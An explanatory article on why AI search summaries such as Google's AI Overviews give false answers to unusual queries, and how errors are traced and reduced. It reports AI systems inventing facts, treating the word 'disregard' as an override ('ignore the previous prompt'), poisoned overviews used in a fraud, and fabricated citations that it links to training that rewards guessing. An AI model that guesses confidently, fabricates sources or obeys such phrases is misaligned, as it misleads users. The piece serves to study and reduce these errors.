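# Why AI search summaries give false answers to unusual queries, and how the errors are reduced

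## How an AI search summary is made, and what makes a query unusual

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows among its results, usually with links to web pages. In June 2026, a Google search for "SCP-426" returned a summary that began "Hello, I am SCP-426, an ordinary four-slice retro toaster". It then described people who had spent months near the toaster, come to think they were toasters too, and hurt or killed themselves trying to behave like toasters.

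The toaster is fictional. It comes from the SCP Foundation, a horror-fiction project written by many people in the style of research files, and in this story anyone who mentions the toaster refers to it in the first person. Dupré reported in *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities* that Google's summaries presented at least 20 SCP entries as fact, although the project's site carries a prominent notice that its entries are fiction.

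Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. Reid (2024) announced them in *Generative AI in Search* on 14 May 2024, after a year of trials under the name Search Generative Experience. They went first to users in the United States, then to more than 100 countries by late October 2024 and more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the number of monthly users above 2.5 billion, so a query that only one user in a million types in a given month still produces some 2,500 answers. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Google had recently merged AI Overviews with AI Mode, a version of search in which AI writes the whole results page.

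### A language model attached to a search engine

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words), the system picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model therefore supplies p(answer | query), the probability of an answer given the query. True answers get high probability only insofar as true statements were the likely ones in the training text.

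Parametric knowledge is what a model can state without reading any document. It tends to be good on subjects that the training text covers often and patchy on others, and it includes nothing from after training ended.

A search engine, by contrast, uses crawlers to fetch web pages and store them in an index, together with signals such as each page's topic and freshness. When a query arrives, ranking software orders the matching pages by their estimated relevance and quality. The ranking is relative, so if the index holds only three matching pages and all three are jokes, one of the jokes comes first.

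Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) joins the two. The system fetches documents for the query, adds text from them to the model's input, and has the model write from there, so the relevant quantity becomes p(answer | query, documents). Google, in its guide for website owners, also calls the technique "grounding" and says it makes answers more accurate and more up to date. It usually should, since a model with the right page in its input no longer depends on its parametric knowledge of the subject. But the model is still predicting words, so it can use that knowledge to fill in whatever the documents leave out, and when the documents are wrong, a wrong answer is often the most probable one.

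### From the query to the displayed answer

In November 2026 Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reproduced at length. The document describes how Google intends the system to work, in enough detail to trace a query through it, but gives no failure rates.

The system first determines whether to show a summary for the query, a step called triggering. At the launch in 2024, Google told 9to5Google that AI Overviews would appear only where its system determined they would be particularly useful. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, described an audit of AI Overviews in which questions triggered a summary far more often than other searches did, and long searches more often than short ones. People with an odd question tend to type it out in full, which makes a summary more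 likely.

The system then runs the search and checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query. The model may also generate related searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, the guide for website owners says that if someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. For an unusual query, a related search may find the one good page that uses a different name for the subject, or it may return pages about a similar but more widely covered subject.

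In the audit that WashU described, 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The researchers took this as a sign of a separate process for choosing sources. Fan-out alone could produce part of the gap, because a page that ranks well for a related search may not rank well for the original one.

The third stage is the selection of passages. For AI Overviews on web searches, Google passes snippets of the ranked pages to the model as the basis for the summary. These short extracts can omit the part of a page that shows readers how to interpret the rest. Someone who opens an SCP entry sees the site's design and can find the notice about fiction, but a few sentences from the middle of the same entry look like a laboratory report. Nobody outside Google can tell from the answer alone whether this happened with the toaster.

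The model then writes the summary. Google has changed models several times, which makes old errors hard to interpret. Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews in January 2026. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced a newer model for Search on 12 November, and according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, that model now handles the "hardest" questions in AI Overviews. Google did not say which questions count as hard or which model answers the rest. A bare code like "SCP-426" looks like an easy query, so it may well go to a less capable model.

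Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen* quotes Google as saying that the new model handles hard-to-understand typos and highly specific requests better, and also improves fan-out. Many unusual queries contain such typos or are highly specific, but the announcement gives no measurements of the improvements. Answers also change without any announcement, so anyone auditing such a system has to record the date of each answer. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) noted that when another outlet retried the SCP searches, some of the summaries correctly labelled the creatures fictional.

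Before the summary appears, automated checks compare its claims with web results and other sources, and the system can still withhold it. The system therefore decides twice whether to show a summary. It can make the first decision from the query alone, while the later one can take the finished draft into account.

Finally, the system attaches links. Google says that the model cites pages that support the response, and that the choice of links to display balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. The visible links are therefore chosen partly for presentation and may not include everything the model had in its input. An outside auditor can see the query, the answer and these links, but not the fan-out searches or the snippets, where many errors probably begin.

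### Six kinds of unusual query

A query is unusual if it is rare in search logs and poorly covered by training data or the web, or if it has no true answer. Rarity matters partly because tests can miss rare queries. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a late May 2024 post about the feature's first errors, that it had tested the feature on samples of typical queries, among other things, and then saw many novel searches once millions of people were using it. A sample of typical queries contains few unusual ones, so a system can do well on the sample and still regularly fail on unusual queries.

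Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the data used to build a system. An AI search summary relies on two bodies of data, the model's training text and the search index of the web. A query can be unlike one but well covered by the other, and the remedy depends on which one lacks coverage.

The mildest kind of unusual query is about a real but obscure subject. In 2025 an AI Overview stated that the footballers Joaquín and Ángel Correa were brothers, and Joaquín had to tell a journalist that they were not related when he joined the Brazilian club Botafogo. The model has seen plenty of text about footballers and about brothers who play football, but little or nothing about whether these two men are related. The web is a somewhat better source, since a biography of either player would normally name his family. Retrieval can fix this kind of error if the right page exists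 and the system finds it.

A data void occurs when the web has no reliable page that answers a query. Google used the term for the question of how many rocks a person should eat, where almost the only page was satire. A model's parametric knowledge covers rocks, digestion and why people shouldn't eat rocks, so a model with no search engine might have given a better answer. Data voids are also easy to fill deliberately with false pages. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as a professional American football player, in a scheme that took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Reliable websites do not publish lists of people who never played in the NFL, so a false page probably had little competition. The SCP entries are a similar case, because the web has many pages about the toaster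 but nearly all of them treat the fiction as real.

Neither body of data covers the content of nonsense or coined phrases. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the example of "Eat the biggest chalupa first", a saying nobody had ever used. The summary explained it as playful advice to start a large challenge or a plentiful meal with its most substantial part. The form of the phrase is familiar, because the web is full of pages that explain idioms and the training text will have contained many of them. The model can therefore write a typical explanation without any facts about the phrase. Random strings of letters lack even a familiar form, and the system sometimes handles them better. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) shows an overview with a message that the query looked like a typo or random keyboard input.

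A false-premise question assumes something untrue, often about an ordinary subject. When someone asked ChatGPT for proof that dinosaurs had built a civilisation, it offered fossil tools and stone engravings as evidence. Models are trained on plenty of text about dinosaurs, but little of it shows someone asking this question and being corrected, because most writers don't deny things that nobody has suggested. Search can add to the problem, because a query that assumes a conspiracy shares more words with pages that promote it than with pages that ignore it. Researchers at the Australian centre ADM+S ran Google searches of this kind about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a scheme to monitor and control residents. They compared the results with those for neutral searches on the same topic.

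A query about a breaking event is unusual because the event is so recent. Suppose a bridge collapses and someone searches for the cause ten minutes later. The collapse happened after the model's training ended, so the model's parametric knowledge cannot include it, though it may well include an older collapse of a similar bridge. The web has only a few early reports, some of them wrong. By the next day it may have hundreds of good pages, and the query is no longer unusual for the search engine, though it is still unusual for the model. Google's documentation lists breaking news with limited coverage as a case where its systems should not show an AI answer.

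The last kind of unusual query is an ordinary word that the model treats as an instruction. In May 2026, Futurism reported that people who searched for "disregard", presumably to get its definition, received an overview that began "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh". "Ignore" and "remember" caused similar behaviour, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026). Google acknowledged that the feature was misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and promised a fix. The model receives the user's query and the developer's instructions as one stream of words, and developers train it to follow instructions, so an imperative verb on its own resembles a command more than a request for a definition. Better sources would not have helped, because the training data and the web already contained definitions of "disregard".

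These kinds overlap in practice. The name of an invented disease is only a coined phrase at first, but once someone publishes a hoax about the disease, the name becomes a data void in which the hoax is the only result.

### Unfaithful answers and false sources

People use "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that the model's evidence does not support, but a statement in an AI search summary can be one without being the other. An answer is grounded if the documents that the system retrieved or cites support it, whether or not those documents are true. The toaster summary was largely grounded but false, because it repeated details from fiction, including the containment chamber. The claim about the Correa brothers may have been grounded in a careless web page, or the model may have linked two men with the same surname without evidence.

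Google wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other products might, because the system shows only information that top web results back up. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread nuances of language on the web, and a shortage of good information. This account fits the rock answer, because the overview linked to a page that did discuss eating rocks. It fits the chalupa answer badly, because no web page gave a meaning for the newly invented saying. The meaning must have come from the model, perhaps with help from pages about similar sayings. The reply to random keyboard input is a milder exception. Schwartz found that Google often shows an overview when it cannot match any web page to the query, so no page backs up the answer.

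The answer alone often does not show which kind of error it contains. The Decoder reported that Google's AI had described "Kyloren syndrome" as a real condition that mothers pass to their children through mutations in mitochondrial DNA. A neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic had invented the syndrome seven years earlier to expose flaws in scientific publishing. If the detail about inheritance came from the hoax, the summary accurately repeated a false source, and the error arose in retrieval or in the judgement of sources. If the model added the detail, the error arose in the writing, and comparing the answer with its sources should have caught it, though that comparison would not catch the toaster error.

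## Tracing a false answer to the step that caused it

Any step between the query and the links can cause a false answer, and the repair depends on which step was at fault. The chalupa and toaster answers, for example, needed different repairs. Six checks usually narrow the cause to one or two steps.

An auditor should save the evidence before running any tests, because answers can change after they get publicity. When reporters from Fortune (2024) searched for pizza, cheese and glue in June 2024, after Google's glue advice had made the news, no AI Overview appeared. The record should include the exact query, the date, the full answer, the links and a copy of every linked page. Other people's screenshots are poor evidence because they can be faked. In May 2024, Google said that a very large number of fakes were circulating, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

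The auditor should also confirm that the box is an AI Overview. When Google cannot generate one, it sometimes shows a featured snippet, a passage taken from a web page. The two can look alike, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026).

### Six checks

**Whether the query has a true answer** determines what the system should have shown: an answer, a correction of the premise, or no summary. An invented saying has no true meaning, so any confident explanation of it means that triggering failed, whatever else went wrong. The model can also fail to abstain when it writes the summary. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved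 text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing.

**Do the linked pages contain the claim?** The auditor splits the answer into claims and looks for each one in the linked pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) automated this check in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* for 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. They found that 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. A contradiction suggests that the model misread a page, while a missing claim suggests that it added something. However, many weather claims failed only because the pages had changed before the researchers' crawler reached them.

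Even when a cited page matches a claim, the page may not have caused it, because the model may have written the claim from what it learned in training (parametric knowledge) and then cited a page that happened to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiment did not reflect real use of the document.

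**Are those pages serious and independent of one another?** Ten pages that copy the same joke count as one source. You can usually detect copying from links back to an original, shared odd phrases and publication dates.

**Does the model give the same answer without search?** If the false claim disappears, the retrieved text probably supplied it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can test this without generating a new answer. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep the original wording, delete the documents from the input and multiply the probabilities of the words that make up the claim:

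p(claim | query) = ∏ p(word | query, preceding words)

If a model is likely to make a claim when given the documents and very unlikely to make it without them, the claim probably came from the documents. If the claim is still likely without them, the cause is less clear, because the same page may have been in the model's training data.

An audit that skips this check may be unable to explain the errors it finds. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) scored AI Overviews on health questions against criteria written by physicians. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the linked pages supported the statements, and overviews without links scored about as well as those with links (40.4% against 39.2% for accuracy and completeness combined). Gemini may have written mostly from parametric knowledge, the system may have found the links afterwards, or the pages may have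 been out of date. The researchers could not tell which without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

Running the same query several times can help show whether the model invented a false detail or copied it from a page. Invented details tend to vary between runs, because the system picks among several likely words. Copied details tend to recur, but so can misconceptions that were common in the training text.

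Adding one good page to the model's sources can show whether the search or the writing step caused a false answer. If the answer becomes correct, the search had failed to supply evidence the model could use. If the answer stays wrong, the writing step is at fault. Only the operator can run this test cleanly, by putting the page directly into the model's input. An outsider can publish a page and wait for Google to index it, but Google may change the system in the meantime.

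| True answer exists? | Claim in linked pages? | Pages serious and independent? | Same answer without search? | Runs agree? | Good page corrects it? | Step to suspect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | Either | None exists | Triggering |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Retrieval and ranking, or triggering if the web had no good page |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Writing: the model does not weigh its sources |
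| Yes | No, they contradict it | Yes | No | Usually | Sometimes | Passage selection if the extract lost the context, otherwise writing |
| Yes | No | Either | Yes | Usually | Yes | Retrieval missed the evidence, and the model used parametric knowledge |
| Yes | No | Either | No | No | Yes | Retrieval missed the evidence, and the model guessed |
| Yes | No, but another retrieved page has it | Either | No | Yes | Either | Choice of links, which only the operator can confirm |

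An AI search summary can be false even when its source is sound. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* described a 2024 case in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The overview named Barack Obama, who is not Muslim, and cited an academic book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" that argued the opposite. The model may have misread the argument or received little more than the title, and we can't tell which from the published answer alone.

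### How many rocks should I eat?

The rocks answer began as a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. In the article, geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day, and a Dr. Joseph Granger suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. ResFrac, a geological software company, reposted the opening paragraph on its website as *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), with a link to the original. A note added to the page in May 2024, which welcomes "our AI visitors", explains that the photo in the article showed one of the company's advisers.

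The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, recorded the overview's advice that "you should eat at least one small rock per day", which cited ResFrac as its source. The query assumes that some number of rocks is right, although the true answer is none. The linked page does contain the claim, but as a joke that comes from The Onion, so the Berkeley geologists, the doctor and the software company count as a single source.

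Outsiders could not run Google's customised model without search, but they had a useful substitute for that test. The Journal also reproduced a post by the journalist Tom Warren saying that the rocks advice had appeared in ordinary featured snippets. A featured snippet shows a piece of a web page, so the error can appear there without a language model writing a summary. This strongly suggests that the choice of source caused the error.

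Other people's searches served as repeated runs. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that overviews were recommending one to three rocks per day. Gruber (2024) recorded a version that gave the Berkeley advice and then warned that pebbles could get stuck in the large intestine. The central claim stayed the same, as one would expect if it was copied from a source. The upper limit of three and the intestine warning are not in the paragraph that ResFrac posted, so they must have come from another page or the model.

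Nobody outside Google could run a controlled test by adding a good page, and news coverage soon filled the web with pages about the error. Still, the evidence supports a fairly firm diagnosis that Google showed a summary where it had almost nothing to summarise and picked a joke as the source. The writing step then failed to catch the joke, although the paragraph it drew on also describes people going to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

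### Glue on pizza

The glue answer came from a much more ordinary query, "cheese not sticking to pizza". Futurism described an overview that first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier. Cooks can answer this question, so it was reasonable to show an overview. Only the claim about glue was absurd.

404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue advice to an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion site. The commenter added that glue would give the pizza "a little unique flavor", according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. People identified the comment by its wording, which is weaker evidence than a link in the overview, but both specify an eighth of a cup of glue, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Google later cited the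 advice in a post as an example of the problems forum content can cause.

The thread's title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", was very close to the query. The comment had only eight upvotes, according to Futurism, so popularity does not explain why the system chose it. Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that something had probably gone wrong in retrieval. He added that a relevant post is not necessarily right, and that "the generation part of the process doesn't question that".

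Shah's account fits the evidence, though running the model without search might not have confirmed it. Google was paying Reddit for access to its data, so the comment could have been in the model's training text as well as in the search results. If the model had recommended glue with search switched off, the comment would still have been the likely source, but the fix would have been different.

### A fictional oil company

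A case from 2026 can be partly diagnosed. A ProPublica reporter investigating a Texas businessman found a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The company is legally registered, but the site described more than 850 employees, six global hubs and executives ProPublica's reporters could find no trace of. The site's phone numbers did not work, and its source code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder.

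An AI Overview nevertheless described the company as real. Screenshots in Techdirt's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), a republication of the article, show another Overview naming the company as a recent winner of an award that its site claimed. The site's domain was registered only that year, so the model is unlikely to have learned about the award in training. Retrieval almost certainly supplied it, probably from the company's own site.

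The second overview also praised the company's "rapid expansion". ProPublica did not list the overview's links or report whether the praise appeared on the site, so the model may have added it. Google told ProPublica that for uncommon searches like these, high-quality information might not exist.

### What Google said and changed

Google had given much the same explanation two years earlier. In the company's late May 2024 post, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, blamed the data void for the rocks answer and sarcastic or "troll-y" forum content for the glue answer. She wrote that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread.

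Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, and listed these:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, and less use of satire and humour
- less use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could offer misleading advice
- restrictions on triggering for queries where overviews had not proved helpful
- further refinements to triggering for health queries, alongside an existing aim of showing no overviews for hard news

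The listed changes all affect when a summary appears or which sources it uses, which matches Reid's diagnosis and the evidence from both cases. None affects how the model writes the summary. Better sources alone would not remove unsupported claims, because Xu and colleagues found that source credibility was largely independent of the share of claims that were supported.

The post gave no before-and-after results for any change. It reported that overviews violated content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so a harmless false answer would not count as a violation. Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but this is not very reassuring because the rocks advice had appeared in both. The glue advice later reappeared, and the SCP summaries of 2026 show that recognising fiction remained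 a problem.

### Whether repeating a false source is hallucination

Google also claimed in Reid's post that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", while Platformer described the same errors as "hallucinating or worse". They were partly using different senses of the word, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination. The rocks answer was faithful to its source but factually false, so Google's claim was right about that answer only in the faithfulness sense.

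Fadeeva and colleagues argue that the word should follow factual truth. On their view, a true statement that no retrieved document supports is not a hallucination, while a false one is, even if a document supports it. They split the probability that a claim is true into two parts:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose a checker is 95% sure that the rocks claim matches its source. If a claim taken from that source has a 2% chance of being true and an unsupported claim has a 50% chance, the probability that the rocks claim is true is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 4%. A system that checks only whether the answer matches its source would publish it on the basis of the 95% score.

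Obtaining the 2% is the hard part. For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate it from the model's own confidence, but they note that this confidence rises when a statement appears in retrieved text, whether or not the statement is true. They tested the method on passages retrieved from Wikipedia, so their results do not show how well it would work on articles from The Onion.

Users care about factual truth, but faithfulness is more useful for finding the faulty step. Even on faithfulness, Google's claim is only roughly right for the current system. Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims, but only 41.9% of overviews had every claim supported. They could not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Using much longer and harder questions,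 Agnoli and colleagues estimated that linked pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable statements that had links.

### When the whole system is visible

An operator can inspect the searches and extracts that outsiders cannot see. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) locates an error by finding where the text containing the answer was lost. If the search never found the right document, retrieval failed. If the search found it but the text was missing from the model's final input, packing failed. If the model had the text and still answered wrongly, generation failed.

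Tracing errors this way is hard to automate. Leung and colleagues built a classifier along similar lines and compared it with their own annotations of 377 wrong answers. Its choice of the responsible stage matched theirs in 57.8% of cases. The classifier attributed too many errors to the writing model, including 40 of the 161 that the annotators had traced to retrieval.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted the faults themselves so that they didn't have to rely on annotators. They used systems that search several times in sequence, changed a fact in the documents from one search, and let the system continue. In 51 failed runs with the fault in the second search, a language model that read the record identified the faulty search 49% of the time. Rerunning one search at a time on clean documents, which is similar to adding a good page, identified it 59% of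 the time, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A simpler method, which looked for the earliest search whose documents lacked the final answer, never succeeded because early searches normally lack that answer even when nothing is wrong. All three methods were also given the correct answer, which an operator investigating a live query may not have.

Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the documents, so their scheme has no category for the rocks error. For the faults it covers, even a rough diagnosis seems to help. Based on their diagnosis, they split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more extracts to the model, and wrong answers on their English test set fell from 832 to 534. They did not compare these changes with ones chosen without a diagnosis, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

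## Why a language model guesses when it does not know

When a false claim appears on none of the pages that a search system retrieved, the model must have supplied it, which models do readily. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

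The paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, traces such guesses to the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict words. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring. The paper argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that post-training leaves many in place because developers' tests reward guessing.

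### False statements from true text

Errors in the training text cause some false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true.

Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Then build a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Look up the probability it gives each statement, and count the statement as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem says:

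generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

For example, a model gives a low probability to true statements it has failed to learn, so the classifier wrongly rejects them. But a calibrated model must give low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in real text. Nearly all low-probability statements are false, so most of that probability goes to errors.

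Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The classifier accepts the 800 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including the 200 true birthdays the model hasn't learned. True statements make up half the test, and the classifier rejects a fifth of them, so its misclassification rate is 10%. The model is calibrated (δ = 0), and there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the lower bound on its error rate is 2 × 10% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because the birthdays it gives for the other 200 people are wrong 364 times in 365.

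The theorem depends on the model's calibration, but not on its architecture or on predicting one word at a time. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts the training text very poorly and its δ is large. The result therefore applies to base models but does not have to hold for a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

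### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list which birthdays a real model has learned, so Kalai and colleagues use a substitute, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birds in a sample belong to species that appeared only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to an unseen species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

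The 20% is approximate because the full bound for birthdays subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from it, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, where δ is zero, that leaves about 18% with 100 million examples but less than 8% with one million. The bound also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else the model has learned helps to predict the answer. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of the theorem, in which a calibrated model's error rate roughly equals the probability of facts missing from its training data.

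Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple word-pair models trained on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only half as fast as the share, but this is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy. This suggests that the trade-off between calibration and errors is real, although the experiments used only word-pair models, which are much simpler than the models behind a search engine, and language models fine-tuned on artificial biographies.

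Experiments on full-sized language models had already linked accuracy to frequency. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. Models did much better when there were many such documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues measured the popularity of a question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Making models larger improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects, while retrieval helped most with unpopular ones.

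Models have learned far more facts since then, but they still get many obscure ones wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question asks in which years a man with a very long Spanish name was vice president. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%. Conversations about law, medicine, research and programming are harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that in these conversations Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

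Rarity does not explain every false answer. Language models are notorious for inventing references, yet a published paper usually appears many times in the training text, on its author's website and in other papers' references. The bound therefore predicts few such errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable way to store titles than a database.

### Why tests reward a guess

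Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it does not know. Most benchmarks discourage this because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing a random date scores better on average, since it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and an abstention scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, then:

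expected score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 60% confident then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

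| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score at 5% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | Above 0% | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −8.5 | −3 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, admitting ignorance could earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

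Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains when unsure. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5, while a model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat them both. Developers use accuracy scores to choose training methods and to decide which version of a model to release, so they can unintentionally encourage guessing.

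Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. They tested this with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models they tested, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, they used a variant that picks the better answer and never abstains.

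The paper acknowledges that everyday prompts rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, and the same is true of searches. A search company could include a penalty in its own instructions to the model, but the same experiment suggests that instructions alone would not be enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too often.

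It is also unproven that scoring caused the habit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models on 900 questions, a third of which had no genuine citation to find. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Post-trained models fabricated much more often when asked for citations, and a control that asked for longer answers did not fully account for the increase. These results would be expected if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced, but models trained to follow instructions might behave the same way when asked for citations they do not have. Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. Testing whether the reward caused the fabrication would require changing the reward during training, which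 the study did not do.

### Familiar names

Some models contain a signal that separates names they know from names they don't. Interpretability researchers look for "features", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the models knew about, and other features that were active for unfamiliar ones. These features help cause refusals and invented answers. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model refused questions about things it knew, and when they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented facts about things it did not know.

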